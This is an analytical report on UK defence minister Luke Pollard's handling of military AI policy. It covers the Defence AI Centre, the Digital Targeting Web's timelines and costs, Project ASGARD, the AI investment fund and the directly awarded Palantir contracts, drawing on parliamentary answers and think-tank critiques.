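# Luke Pollard on AI adoption, the Defence AI Centre and digital targeting in UK defence

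## Pollard's office and the Defence AI Centre

Luke Pollard has been the Labour Member of Parliament (MP) for Plymouth Sutton and Devonport since 2017 and a minister in the UK Ministry of Defence since July 2024. The ministry already uses artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks as different as helicopter maintenance and intelligence analysis, and successive governments have promised to use much more of it. Pollard often answers MPs' questions about progress on this.

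Pollard joined the Ministry of Defence on 9 July 2024 as Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for the Armed Forces, the lowest of the three ministerial ranks. On 6 September 2025 he was promoted to Minister of State for Defence Readiness and Industry, succeeding Maria Eagle. He kept that job when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and LBC listed him among the ministers staying in the same role. The government's profile page, *Luke Pollard MP*, gives the date as 21 July 2026, but that is when he was reappointed. He still held the post on 10 November 2026, when he spoke at a maritime event (*Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP's speech at ISPC*). He argued there that one minister covers both readiness and industry because Ukraine has shown that forces cannot be ready unless the country invests in the companies behind them. His brief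 therefore includes the firms that sell AI to the armed forces.

Pollard has served under three defence secretaries in that time. John Healey signed the ministry's main letter on AI on 10 June 2026 and resigned the next day. He accused the government of committing too little money to defence, AFP reported in *Dan Jarvis named new UK defence minister* (2026). Dan Jarvis took over and published the spending plan of 30 June. Pollard signed neither the letter nor the plan. Wes Streeting took the oath as defence secretary on 21 July, according to the Privy Council (2026). The junior ministers did not change, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*.

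### What an answer to Parliament can show

Much of what Pollard has told Parliament about AI is in written answers. Officials usually draft these replies to members' written questions, and the ministry issues them in a minister's name. They are good evidence of what the department will say on the record but weak evidence of what the minister thinks, since a different minister with the same brief would probably have approved the same words.

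Ministers give oral answers in the Commons chamber, where departments take turns. Members table their opening questions in advance, so the minister's first reply is as scripted as a written one. Members can then follow up without giving notice of the wording, and the minister must improvise from a briefing pack. Urgent questions leave even less time to prepare, because a member applies to the Speaker that day and, if the Speaker agrees, a minister must come to the chamber within hours. Both kinds of exchange show more of a minister's own emphasis, but they seldom show disagreement, because ministers must defend government policy in public whatever they argued in private. Speeches have the same limits. At the November 2026 event, Pollard joked about the official at the back of the room who notes every word a minister changes.

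### The strategy Labour inherited

Conservative ministers wrote the AI strategy that Pollard later became responsible for. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* came out in June 2022 with a foreword by Ben Wallace, then defence secretary. It defines AI broadly, as a family of general-purpose technologies that may let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data. Its vision is for the ministry to be the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size in AI.

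Four objectives follow:

- make the organisation "AI ready", through skills, policies, data and computing
- adopt AI at pace and scale for military advantage
- strengthen the British companies and researchers who work on AI for defence and security
- shape AI developments abroad in favour of security, stability and democratic values

The ministry also split the technology by maturity. "AI Now" meant established techniques such as machine learning, ready for use across the organisation, while "AI Next" meant cutting-edge research.

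The Strategy states that there is "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Every command and business unit had to work out its own uses for AI and respond with a plan within six months. Two small central bodies, one of them the Defence AI Centre, were to keep the overall effort coherent.

### How the centre works

Boris Johnson announced the centre in November 2020, and it began work in mid-2022. *The Defence AI Centre*, a launch post by the ministry's information technology arm, Defence Digital, lists three aims for it: to champion AI across the ministry, to enable local teams to adopt it by providing common services and expertise, and to innovate by developing and scaling its own projects.

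The centre is federated, meaning that three existing organisations lead it together. They are Defence Digital; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does the ministry's research; and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support, the organisation that buys and maintains equipment. A project team anywhere in the armed forces is supposed to be able to draw on all three, from the first experiment to use in service.

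The other central body, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, sets the policy frameworks under which the rest of the ministry develops and uses AI, while the centre leads on research and technical matters. In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), taken that March under the Conservatives, the senior official Paul Lincoln placed the unit in head office, reporting to him as second permanent secretary. Lincoln called the arrangement "hub-and-spoke", in which the hub sets policy and standards and the commands deliver against their own requirements. The unit's role overlaps with the centre's. Lincoln told the members that the unit was responsible for "championing" AI and for coherence across the organisation, and championing AI is also the first of the centre's three aims. When the chair asked who was in charge overall, the procurement minister James Cartlidge named the Secretary of State,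 with Lincoln responsible day to day.

By November 2025 the centre had moved into a new structure. It was part of the ministry's Digital Function, within the National Armaments Director Group, which combines buying, science, innovation and support. Commodore Rachel Singleton headed the centre at the time.

That month the centre announced a testing service for companies that want to sell AI to the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot platform built with the British company Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Suppliers submit models, and the Arena tests their performance, reliability, robustness and security for military uses. It can assess up to 100 models at once. Suppliers get feedback to help improve their products, and the better ones go forward to procurement teams. The method grew out of earlier Royal Navy work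 in which the ministry itself tested models from several suppliers side by side.

The Arena helps buyers screen AI systems, but a good score does not clear a system for use, which requires fuller testing before deployment. The ministry bases the assessments on military requirements such as JSP 936, its internal rules for dependable AI, but the main benefit it claims for the platform is saving time. Singleton's team aimed to have it live by March 2026. The AI chapter of the ministry's spending plan, published three months after that target, does not mention the Arena.

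### What the Defence Committee found

A sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee took evidence on AI in defence in early 2024, but the July election that brought Labour into office stopped the inquiry before it could report. The full committee in the new Parliament completed the inquiry and published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* on 10 January 2025.

The committee's report is best known for finding that defence is an "under-developed" part of the British AI sector. The committee acknowledged that the evidence for this is patchy, because little public data exists and nobody knows how many of the 3,713 British AI companies counted in 2023 do defence work. Two consultancies put the military AI sector at about £285 million in 2023. Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the inquiry that the country had no separate defence AI ecosystem and that fewer than one in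 five start-ups lasted four years. But Soare also gave an estimate that Britain invests twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany. Britain's weakness is clearest in comparison with the United States and China, but the committee did not think it should try to match either on scale.

Its criticism of the ministry is better supported. Members found a "say-do gap" between speeches about AI and what the department bought and used. Few applications had got past small experiments. The ministry missed the Strategy's deadline of the end of 2022 for cloud computing that could hold Secret material. Two and a half years after the Strategy was published, only the Army had produced a full public AI strategy of its own; the Navy had a roadmap but kept it private. Some witnesses who wanted faster buying, including Palantir and Anduril, sell to defence ministries and stand to gain from it, but the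 findings about the missed deadline and missing plans do not depend on their testimony. Lincoln had told the sub-committee that the ministry had made "substantial progress" on the Strategy's actions. Soare's concern was that outsiders could not check this because the implementation plan was not public.

Witnesses welcomed the centre, and Palantir's Phil Morris said it had made significant progress, but industry witnesses could not say where it was based or whether it had a physical presence. The trade body techUK did not know whether it had authority over the separate AI centres in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The committee thought that having a one-star officer as its head suggested limited influence. It recommended premises for the centre and industry placements, and wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to lead their transformation, with AI as a major part.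 Retired Air Marshal Edward Stringer had warned against putting a single official in charge of AI specifically, which he thought would produce conferences and little that worked. In a statement to the Commons on 13 January 2025, the sub-committee's chair hoped that the department would come to do "more than it says".

The committee published the *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) on 4 April. Later events match the committee's recommendations only in part. In June 2026 the ministry set up Taskforce RAID, a unit that reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, to get AI to the front line quickly. The committee had wanted Strategic Command, the headquarters for work across the services, to keep AI coherent, but the ministry has given that task to the Digital Function.

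### Pollard on everyday AI

Pollard's own statements on routine AI use are brief. In May 2025, following up an earlier reply to question 43148, a member asked whether the department had used AI to support routine operations or in policy work for operational matters. In his written answer of 15 May 2025, Pollard described AI support to routine operations as "ambitious, safe and responsible", in line with JSP 936. He added that the same laws apply whether or not operations use AI, and that commanders remain responsible for their decisions. His answer in effect confirmed that the department had used AI in routine operations, but it gave no examples or figures and did not address policy work.

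A partial answer came eighteen months later, from a freedom of information request. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify its output. If that was already the case in May 2025, Pollard's officials had no figures to give him.

Pollard's second answer was more detailed. On 29 August 2025, a member asked which AI tools the AI and automation centre at Defence Equipment and Support was using. Pollard replied in writing on 7 September 2025, a day after his promotion. He called the centre a "team" and said it used commercial cloud-based tools, some of them open source. The team builds its software on the Digital Backbone, the ministry's shared networks, cloud services and data systems, and uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service "where appropriate".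 The answer confirmed that officials who buy weapons and equipment were working with a leading American company's models, but Pollard declined to list individual tools, saying that they change quickly.

Neither answer mentions the Defence AI Centre, although Defence Equipment and Support is one of the Centre's three parent organisations. The team in the September answer is a separate body with a similar name. In these two answers, at least, Pollard explained everyday AI in terms of rules and local teams. This is broadly what the 2022 Strategy would lead one to expect when no one owns AI overall.

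The fullest statement on everyday use of AI is the Ministry of Defence's letter of 10 June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), which came from Healey and four senior leaders rather than Pollard. They told staff that they wanted a shift away from "scepticism and occasional use". They promised to improve the tools available to all personnel, to encourage everyone to use AI and take existing training within a year, and to put AI into the objectives of every civil servant. The letter does not mention the Defence AI Centre either.

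### The investment plan and the missing successor

The centre appears again three weeks later in the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), or DIP, one of two documents that now govern defence policy. The other, the Strategic Defence Review (SDR) of June 2025, is a ten-year programme of reform whose recommendations the government undertook to carry out. The DIP is meant to fund that programme and gives figures for the four financial years to 2029/30. It covers the major choices rather than the whole budget, and the ministry must report progress against it to Parliament every year, with the first report due by July 2027.

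In the DIP the ministry says it will develop the centre as "Defence's enduring centre for AI delivery". "Enduring" means the centre has a future, which the June letter had left open. "Delivery" is a bigger role than the centre had in the 2022 Strategy, which made it the focal point for research and technical issues. But the phrase comes in a sentence about recruiting and training specialists, and the list of AI investments that follows gives sums for four other items and none for the centre. The ministry also describes one of those items, Project FRONTIER, as the "enduring means" of providing decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options while a person decides. The plan does not make clear how the centre, FRONTIER and the taskforce will divide the work.

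The Defence Strategic Approach to AI should address that. Healey and his colleagues first promised it in their letter of 10 June, and the ministry repeated the promise in the DIP. Each area of Defence is to respond with detailed implementation and action plans. The ministry asked for much the same in 2022, with a six-month deadline, and one full public strategy resulted. It has not published a deadline for the new plans.

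No published version had been found by early December 2026. Official interest does not seem to have waned with the change of prime minister. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. The ministry's most recent full AI strategy is still the one from June 2022. Palantir told the parliamentary inquiry in early 2024 that other armed forces and private companies were already using several of the capabilities that the strategy lists under "AI Next".

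## The Digital Targeting Web: purpose, dates and cost

The Digital Targeting Web is a planned network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. It will use AI but is mainly an effort to connect existing systems. It gets £1.8 billion over four years, while the four AI items in the DIP add up to £300 million over the same period. John Healey announced the web in May 2025, shortly before the SDR came out, and MPs have been asking Pollard since late 2025 when it will arrive.

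### How the web is meant to work

The web has three parts. Sensors, such as radars, satellites and drones, detect a possible threat. Deciders are people who use software to help them work out what the sensors have found and choose a response. Effectors, including cyber operations as well as missiles and aircraft, act on the target. The armed forces already have all three, but they lack a quick way to pass a target from one service's sensor to another service's weapon because the data sits in separate systems with different security classifications.

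The government's own example comes from the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* (2025). A sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat, and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or an offensive cyber operation disables it. The example skips most of the work in between. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a list of problems that it wants companies to solve, makes it possible to fill in the steps and to see where AI could enter:

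1. The ship or satellite picks something up. AI could sort through the incoming feeds, discard noise and flag likely targets for a person to examine.
2. The data travels to a headquarters, perhaps over a jammed or broken link. Software could send the most urgent material first and store the rest until the connection returns. It could also control access, so that allies receive only what they are entitled to see.
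3. Software combines the report with other sources, such as drone footage and intelligence records, and checks that they all refer to the same object.
4. A commander chooses between the F-35, the drone and the cyber operation. Machine learning could rank targets by risk and by the aims of the mission, then match each one to a suitable effector. The ministry's condition is that humans stay "in the loop" and take the decisions.
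5. The chosen effector acts, and sensors check the result. AI could redirect drones to keep watching the area.

AI has the most influence over the outcome at the fourth step, even though a person decides. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives a second example in its May 2026 briefing, in which a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms it, and the system finds the best weapon nearby. A commander in that position chooses from options that software has already narrowed.

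The ministry bases its case for speed on Ukraine, arguing that Ukrainian forces stopped an encircling Russian advance early in the war because they could find and attack targets quickly and in large numbers. Ukraine has since built a digital system called DELTA, which POST describes as similar in kind to the Digital Targeting Web but different in structure and purpose. Ukraine's digital ministry says DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, though this is the government's figure for its own system.

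The ship-to-jet example may also be misleading about what the web will deliver first. Noah Sylvia and Major Laurence Thomson examined the early plans in *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* (2025), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. They found that the work seemed to focus on deliberate targeting, meaning planned strikes on targets that staff have studied in advance. The first users may therefore get better planning software well before a ship can pass a fleeting target to a jet.

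### Three promises with different dates

Talk of "delivering" the web can refer to any of three things:

- the first working elements, or minimum viable product, due in 2026
- a wider web across the armed forces in 2027, which the SDR recommended and the government accepted
- full implementation, for which Pollard has declined to give a date

Even specialists have conflated them. Sylvia and Thomson wrote that the government had committed to full operational capability by the end of 2027. The SDR recommended only "a digital targeting web in 2027", and Sylvia and Thomson themselves found it unclear what would meet that recommendation.

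Most of Pollard's written answers on the Digital Targeting Web carry the heading *Military Intelligence*, including his answer of 10 December 2025 (question 96241). In it, he told an MP that the department "aims to deliver" the first elements in 2026 and that their contents were "still being defined". He said that no target date "has been established" for full implementation.

Eight days later, an MP raised the web in the Commons during questions on a statement about Ukraine. Pollard, speaking without a drafted reply, gave a more ambitious account. According to Hansard (2025), he said that any target must be able to enter the same decision-making process as any sensor that could detect it and any effector that could attack it. "We are piecing that together," he added, saying that early steps had been taken and that money was going into developing the concept further. An MP tabled another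 written question on the subject that same day.

In his reply of 5 January 2026, Pollard gave the first indication of what the 2026 elements would be, describing them as "the digitisation of selected targeting processes" to increase scale, speed and precision. This is much more modest than connecting any sensor to any effector. The Challenge Book mentions the long, static documents that staff still use to present targets, and replacing some of those with live maps would fit Pollard's description. In December the department had not set an end date, but in January Pollard said that none "will be given", because the UK must keep adapting how it targets to remain competitive.

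Pollard gave two answers about the web on 21 January. In one, he was asked whether plans for a wider web by 2027 were on schedule. He said the department was "progressing plans" through Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, formerly Strategic Command, and would monitor progress so that delivery "remains on track". The plans included a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office to coordinate the work across defence. In the other, he again refused to give a date for the "full" web. Together, the answers mean that the 2027 web will not be the complete one.

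The wording about the first elements also changed, though not in one direction. On 30 January Pollard said that the ministry was "on course to deliver" them later in the year. By 5 February he had returned to "aims to deliver", and he explained that the web was an "ecosystem" without the milestones of a conventional project. In an answer of 20 April headed *Navy: Guided Weapons*, he said that the ministry "will deliver" them in 2026. The MP had asked for the month, but Pollard did not give one. Officials reuse paragraphs from one reply to the next, so the change of verb is weak evidence that the ministry had grown more confident, though it did give MPs a firmer promise to hold him to.

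Pollard's reason for refusing to give a completion date is only partly convincing. The need for constant change explains why the web will never be finished, but not why the Ministry of Defence could not estimate when it would do everything originally asked of it. Military equipment often reaches that point, known as full operating capability, and then receives upgrades for decades. The ministry's DIP, published five months after Pollard's second refusal, lists raising the web to "its full operating capability" among the major investments of 2030–35. That period is too wide to serve as a target date, but it rules out 2027.

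By early December 2026, no announcement had come to light that the ministry had delivered the first elements. On 3 November, Sylvia still described them as a commitment in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, but found that the initiative had "progressed significantly" in both concept and technical integration. Troops already have some of the software. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin of Cyber and Specialist Operations Command told the defence publisher Janes in March that the UK Commando Force had tested a first version in Norway. Strasdin expected an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK DIP 2026*. The first elements are so loosely defined that the ministry could present that upgrade as the promised product, and outsiders would find it hard to disagree.

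The Defence-wide Secret Cloud is meant to store and process operational data at the Secret classification. The ministry calls it the foundation of the Digital Targeting Web and promised a first usable version "later in 2026". Sylvia and Thomson noted in 2025 that the Secret cloud appeared to have already missed two deadlines. In his answer of 30 January, Pollard described an existing Google contract for Secret-level cloud services as separate from the web, but in June the ministry counted a Secret cloud as part of the web's funding. Neither document makes clear whether Google is supplying that cloud.

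### What the web costs

Published summaries of the DIP contradict one another, so the best starting point is the plan's own figures for the Digital Targeting Web and the Digital Backbone it will run on.

| | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Highlighted within that total | 2030–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8bn | £740m | at least £17bn, shared with the Backbone |
| Digital Backbone | £5.5bn | £420m | included in the figure above |

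In *DefTech and the DIP*, the trade body techUK told its members that the £420 million took the Backbone to £1.8 billion, but £1.8 billion is the total for the web. Janes called the £1.8 billion "additional", but the plan does not compare it with any earlier budget. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* rounded it up to "nearly £2 billion".

The £740 million covers targeting, imagery analysis, mapping, the Secret Cloud, and position, navigation and timing data. Some of this would be needed even without the Digital Targeting Web. The ministry describes position, navigation and timing data as critical to the country's trade and industry as well as its defence. The plan does not itemise the remaining £1.06 billion or so. It also does not show how much of the money falls in 2026/27, when the first elements are due.

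In May 2025, Healey promised "more than £1 billion" without saying over what period. The later figure is larger, but it is unclear from the two figures whether the ministry found new money, extended the period or counted more programmes.

In July 2026 an MP asked Pollard what the £5.5 billion for the Backbone would buy beyond the £420 million. In his answer of 15 July to question 16678 (Ministry of Defence, *Military Intelligence*, 2026), he listed cloud platforms, secure networks, data centres, applications and cyber defences, but gave no sum for any of them. He said the £420 million pays for four urgent measures to make the Backbone more resilient, involving cyber defence, cryptography and the gateways between networks. He withheld further detail on security grounds.

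In the DIP, by contrast, the ministry presented the £420 million as money to improve connectivity and replace fragmented networks. Pollard applied the promise about fragmented networks to the Backbone as a whole. Better gateways could serve both purposes, but someone who read only the plan would have expected the £420 million to go mainly on new networks rather than on protection against attack.

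The sums after 2030 are larger and less certain. The web and Backbone together average about £1.8 billion a year until 2029/30. If the £17 billion covers five years, the average rises to £3.4 billion. Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office found the investment plan lacks detail after 2030 and warned of a "bow wave" of spending pressure. The web's full operating capability depends on spending after 2030.

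Late decisions have already delayed the contracts. In his answer of 9 December 2025, Pollard said that the Ministry of Defence had signed no contracts for the web's capabilities or equipment since 16 June. It was paying only for short-term outside help with preparation and planning, because investment decisions belonged in the DIP. The DIP did not appear until 30 June 2026, halfway through the year of the first deadline. In the meantime, the ministry released the Challenge Book on 20 March 2026 as the basis for twelve months of talks with industry. Sylvia and Thomson had warned that such delays favour large firms, which can afford to work on the web for months before being paid.

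### Project ASGARD

The Army's Project ASGARD, which the ministry announced in October 2024, is the clearest working example of what the web is supposed to do. ASGARD is a communications and decision-making network rather than a weapon. The Army took a prototype to Estonia in 2025 for NATO's Exercise Hedgehog.

In *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, Drone Wars, which campaigns against military drones, quotes a reporter's description of the prototype from a ministry briefing. The reporter said it had fast tactical networks, AI-powered fire control software and "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools". These components closely match the steps of the worked example. The network carries reports from sensors, the recommendation tools suggest what to attack, and the fire control software helps direct the weapons.

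The next big test of ASGARD was Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026, which involved hundreds of British soldiers. It tested ASGARD at the level of a corps, a formation that commands several divisions. A corps headquarters has many more reports to sort and weapons to choose from than a smaller unit, so testing there gives a better idea of how the software would cope in a large war.

ASGARD's main purpose is to make strikes faster, but no before-and-after measurement from either exercise appears to be public. POST's briefing says the system will help soldiers attack from much greater distances but gives no figure for speed. To demonstrate a gain, the Army would have to time the same task with and without ASGARD, preferably while an opponent jams its communications. RUSI's November paper recommends exercises at a realistic scale that check whether data passes between the services and whether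 it changes results on the battlefield.

ASGARD also shows how hard it is to define the web's boundaries. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in mid-January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that had won a four-year contract to develop ASGARD's decision-support software. Weeks earlier, Pollard had told Parliament that the ministry had signed no contracts for the web's capabilities. The ASGARD award came later, so it does not contradict him. Drone Wars counts ASGARD as part of the web, but the ministry lists them as separate programmes in the DIP. Under the ministry's classification, the web can have few contracts of its own while companies are being paid to build the systems it will connect.

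### Connecting the services and the allies

The Digital Targeting Web will fail if each service builds a network only for its own use. The Royal Air Force has NEXUS, a cloud-based system that uses AI to support command decisions, and the Navy is developing a Maritime Fighting Web. In July 2026 an MP asked how far ASGARD, NEXUS, another project called BOYD and the Digital Targeting Web were designed to work together.

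Pollard's reply to question 16680, also titled *Military Intelligence* (2026), repeated what he had told the same MP in answer 15524. He called interoperability a core design principle and said the projects were "being actively aligned" to common standards. Full interoperability was "the intent", so the projects did not yet work together fully. In November, RUSI was still urging the ministry to publish the web's standards and reference architecture, the technical outline that companies need to build compatible products.

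Sylvia and Thomson thought the larger obstacle was authority. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the web's results, the National Armaments Director Group for its technical delivery, and each service for its own targeting. The command can coordinate the others but has little power to overrule them. The Defence Targeting Enterprise Office that Pollard described three months later does not obviously solve this, since he said it would enable the "orchestration" of work across defence, which the command was already doing. RUSI's first recommendation in November 2026 was to give the web's leaders more authority and resources.

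The ministry wants to send British targeting data directly to an ally's weapon using NATO standards. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), by Robert Tollast, Sylvia and Matthew Savill, warns that shared data formats will not make allies agree on what to attack. According to the UK Defence Journal, they argue that one country's system might mark a site as a risk to civilians while an unconnected allied system marks it as a legitimate target. Two allies might also waste scarce weapons on the same target. They want governments to align their targeting policies now, before a war starts.

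Their most serious criticism concerns the value of speed. The web's core team has adopted the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards are extra steps, which inherently slow the process even when software carries them out. They are right about any single check, but the team could make the whole process faster than it is today by automating checks that people now do by hand. The team would need to show that the automated versions catch as many mistakes.

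The paper also questions whether faster targeting contributes much to winning. Israel's campaign in Gaza and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 were historic in their speed and scale, yet the three analysts do not think either can so far be called a strategic victory. They worry that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time will displace human judgement. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported the project, so hostility to the defence industry is unlikely to explain these doubts.

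In Ukraine, however, quick targeting helped a defending army stop an invasion. Several scenarios in the Challenge Book also involve defending NATO territory, where speed could matter a great deal. But British officials told companies in 2025 that their goal was to increase "targeting scale, pace and precision by 2030". They could achieve all three without knowing whether the extra strikes would help win a war.

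## Spending on AI and the Palantir contract

The ministry will pay Palantir, an American data software company, £240.6 million over three years under a single agreement. That is about £80 million a year, slightly more than the £75 million a year that the DIP's four AI programmes cost together. MPs have questioned Pollard much more sharply about the Palantir agreement than about the programmes.

### The AI investment fund

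Recommendation 29 of the SDR called for a protected Defence AI Investment Fund, whose money the ministry could not divert to other uses. Maria Eagle, Pollard's predecessor, accepted it for the government in a written answer of 17 June 2025 (UK Parliament, *Defence: Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In an answer published under the same heading on 20 October, Pollard told an MP that "good progress" had been made on the AI components that would form the basis of the fund. He said that the ministry would announce the fund's scope in the DIP that autumn, but the plan came out eight months later.

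On 2 February 2026, Pollard told Parliament which five projects had been shortlisted in a "Defence AI sprint". They covered reasoning software for decisions, AI for the Digital Targeting Web, autonomous missions, cyber defence and a model trained on underwater sound. He did not say whether the fund would pay for them, though the underwater sound model resembles one of the four programmes that the Ministry of Defence listed in the DIP.

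| Programme | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | £100m | Get AI into military use quickly, starting with four problems |
| Project FRONTIER and "other enablers" | £100m | Decision support at all security classifications, and preparation for more powerful AI |
| Land AI C2 (command and control) | £80m | Applications that help Army commanders decide faster and better |
| AI for underwater dominance | £20m | Process the large volumes of data from underwater surveillance |

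It is unclear which of these programmes make up the promised fund. The DIP's chapter on AI mentions a protected fund but gives no sum for it. The executive summary announces £200 million for Taskforce RAID and FRONTIER together, with "AI investment fund" in brackets after RAID. In July an MP asked how much capital the fund had invested. The ministry replied on 19 August that £7.2 million of the "£200 million AI investment fund and associated initiatives" was existing committed activity (question 17796, UK Parliament, *Defence: Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

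RAID's £100 million is most likely the fund, and FRONTIER the associated initiative, because the ministry calls RAID's budget ringfenced but not FRONTIER's. Land AI C2 and the underwater programme fall outside the £200 million. If this reading is right, the ringfenced money comes to about £25 million a year. The ministry will spend much more than that on AI within larger programmes such as drones and the Digital Targeting Web, but it has not published a total.

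RAID stands for Rapid AI Delivery. The commands that will use its work set its priorities, and it has four tasks:

- automate parts of military planning, so that staff can produce and revise plans faster
- use AI to run swarms of uncrewed vehicles
- combine intelligence from many sources quickly and reliably enough to support decisions
- give forces a live picture of the radio and radar signals around them, including where an enemy is disrupting them

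RAID reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, so its requests do not have to go through the ministry's buying organisation first. The taskforce also has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. In the same announcement, Knighton promised that it would not be "just another piece of window dressing". The taskforce works in sprints of six to nine months. If the first ones began at the launch in June 2026, they should finish between December 2026 and March 2027.

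Industry reacted cautiously. Bloxham, an investor quoted by Sifted, called RAID "a credible attempt to move at the speed of software", but Sifted reported that investors did not yet see it as a structural reset. Others in the industry said unclear funding and bureaucracy had slowed similar efforts.

The ministry is increasing funding for FRONTIER, an established programme, partly because it regards computing power as a critical limit on what the armed forces can do with AI.

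### The agreements with Palantir

Palantir's software combines data from separate systems into one model of an organisation's people, equipment and work. Users can then look up any of these and see what it is connected to, instead of searching several databases. The Ministry of Defence has dealt with the company since at least 2015, according to *Revealed*, Colbert's (2026) investigation for the news site The Nerve.

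The first of the two enterprise agreements, signed under the Conservatives, gave the whole ministry access to Palantir's tools at every security classification. It ran from December 2022 to November 2025 and was worth £75 million, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). It was a direct award, meaning there was no competition for the contract.

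On 18 September 2025 John Healey signed a strategic partnership with Palantir. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* said that Palantir would invest "up to £1.5bn" in the UK, create up to 350 jobs, base its European defence business in London and mentor small British firms. The partners would also identify defence work worth up to £750 million over five years. Pollard later told MPs that the government had secured £1.5 billion, omitting the "up to".

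The second enterprise agreement, another direct award, followed on 30 December. It is worth £240.6 million and runs from April 2026 to March 2029.

Pollard has described the link between the partnership and the new contract in two ways. On 10 February 2026 he told the Commons that the ministry had negotiated the partnership as part of developing the new enterprise agreement, and he listed the investment among the contract's benefits. In a written answer on 27 February, he called the partnership non-binding and said that the ministry had negotiated the contract afterwards through a separate process. In *Land and Expand*, David Allen Green, a former government procurement lawyer, argues that a promise of investment should play no part in choosing a supplier. Pollard's 27 February account avoids that problem, but it makes the promised £1.5 billion investment a weaker defence of the contract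 and suggests that the government could not enforce the pledge.

### Why there was no competition

The Procurement Act 2023 allows direct awards on certain grounds. In his answer of 17 February, Pollard gave two:

- Under paragraph 6 of Schedule 5, a public body may go straight to one supplier if, for technical reasons, only that supplier can do the work and there is no reasonable alternative.
- Under paragraph 7, it may stay with an existing supplier if a change would bring in something different or incompatible, causing disproportionate technical difficulties.

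The Ministry of Defence's *UK5: Transparency Notice* (2025) states that the ministry's analytics run on an architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support. A new supplier would have to rebuild it and have it reaccredited at the required security levels, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff. These changes would disrupt operations and planning already under way.

These facts support paragraph 7 much better than paragraph 6. Only Palantir can license its software, but another company might be able to meet the same military need with a different product. In a later answer, on 4 March, Pollard cited only paragraph 7 and stressed continuity.

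The 2022 award created the difficulty of switching. Green notes that the contract lists a schedule for an exit management plan, which should have set out how another supplier could take over. The ministry has not published the schedule. Green infers that any plan in it was not good enough to allow a competition three years later, and calls this a procurement failure. The inference is reasonable, although the ministry might have had a workable plan and still judged switching too disruptive during operations.

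### Pollard's defence in the Commons

James Cartlidge, by then the Conservative defence spokesman, brought the contract to the Commons as an urgent question on 10 February 2026. Pollard made four main points in reply:

- the armed forces need the software and use it every day
- the data stays in the UK under the ministry's control
- Palantir cannot change those arrangements without the ministry's consent
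- the ministry keeps this contract, like all others, under constant review

The military need was the least disputed issue. Cartlidge said his question was not about Palantir as a company and accepted that the ministry rightly awards many contracts without competition. But the ministry could need data software without needing Palantir's. Clive Lewis, a Labour MP, said the Swiss army had rejected the company on national security grounds. Pollard answered that the ministry buys from foreign firms when no British one could do the work, or when the foreign product is faster, better or cheaper. Without rival bids, the ministry had to rely on its own assessment of the market.

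Pollard was more specific about data, saying that the contract guarantees the ministry control of both its data and the system on which Palantir's software runs. Calum Miller, for the Liberal Democrats, wanted a firm guarantee that no data would leave the ministry, because it might reach the White House. Keeping data in Britain does not fully settle that concern. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026) reported that the Commons science and technology committee has since asked what the government would do if Washington used the Cloud Act, an American law on access to data. The committee was asking about citizens' data across government. The ministry's control of its own systems should reduce the risk in defence, but Pollard did not discuss the law.

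The consent requirement protects the ministry from changes it does not want, but is less useful when the ministry wants a change that only Palantir can make. Lauren Sullivan, a Labour MP, asked about lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great cost, and whether there was an exit strategy. Pollard said he took lock-in "very seriously" but then returned to where data is held and who controls it.

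Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, quoted the ministry's notice about the cost of switching and asked again for the exit strategy. This time Pollard said that contracts were under review and that he wanted more British companies to supply AI. The review has some substance, since the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) provides for quarterly reports on whether the software is available, how fast Palantir responds to problems and whether it meets programme deadlines. These reports could show that the service was poor, but they would not provide the ministry with an alternative supplier.

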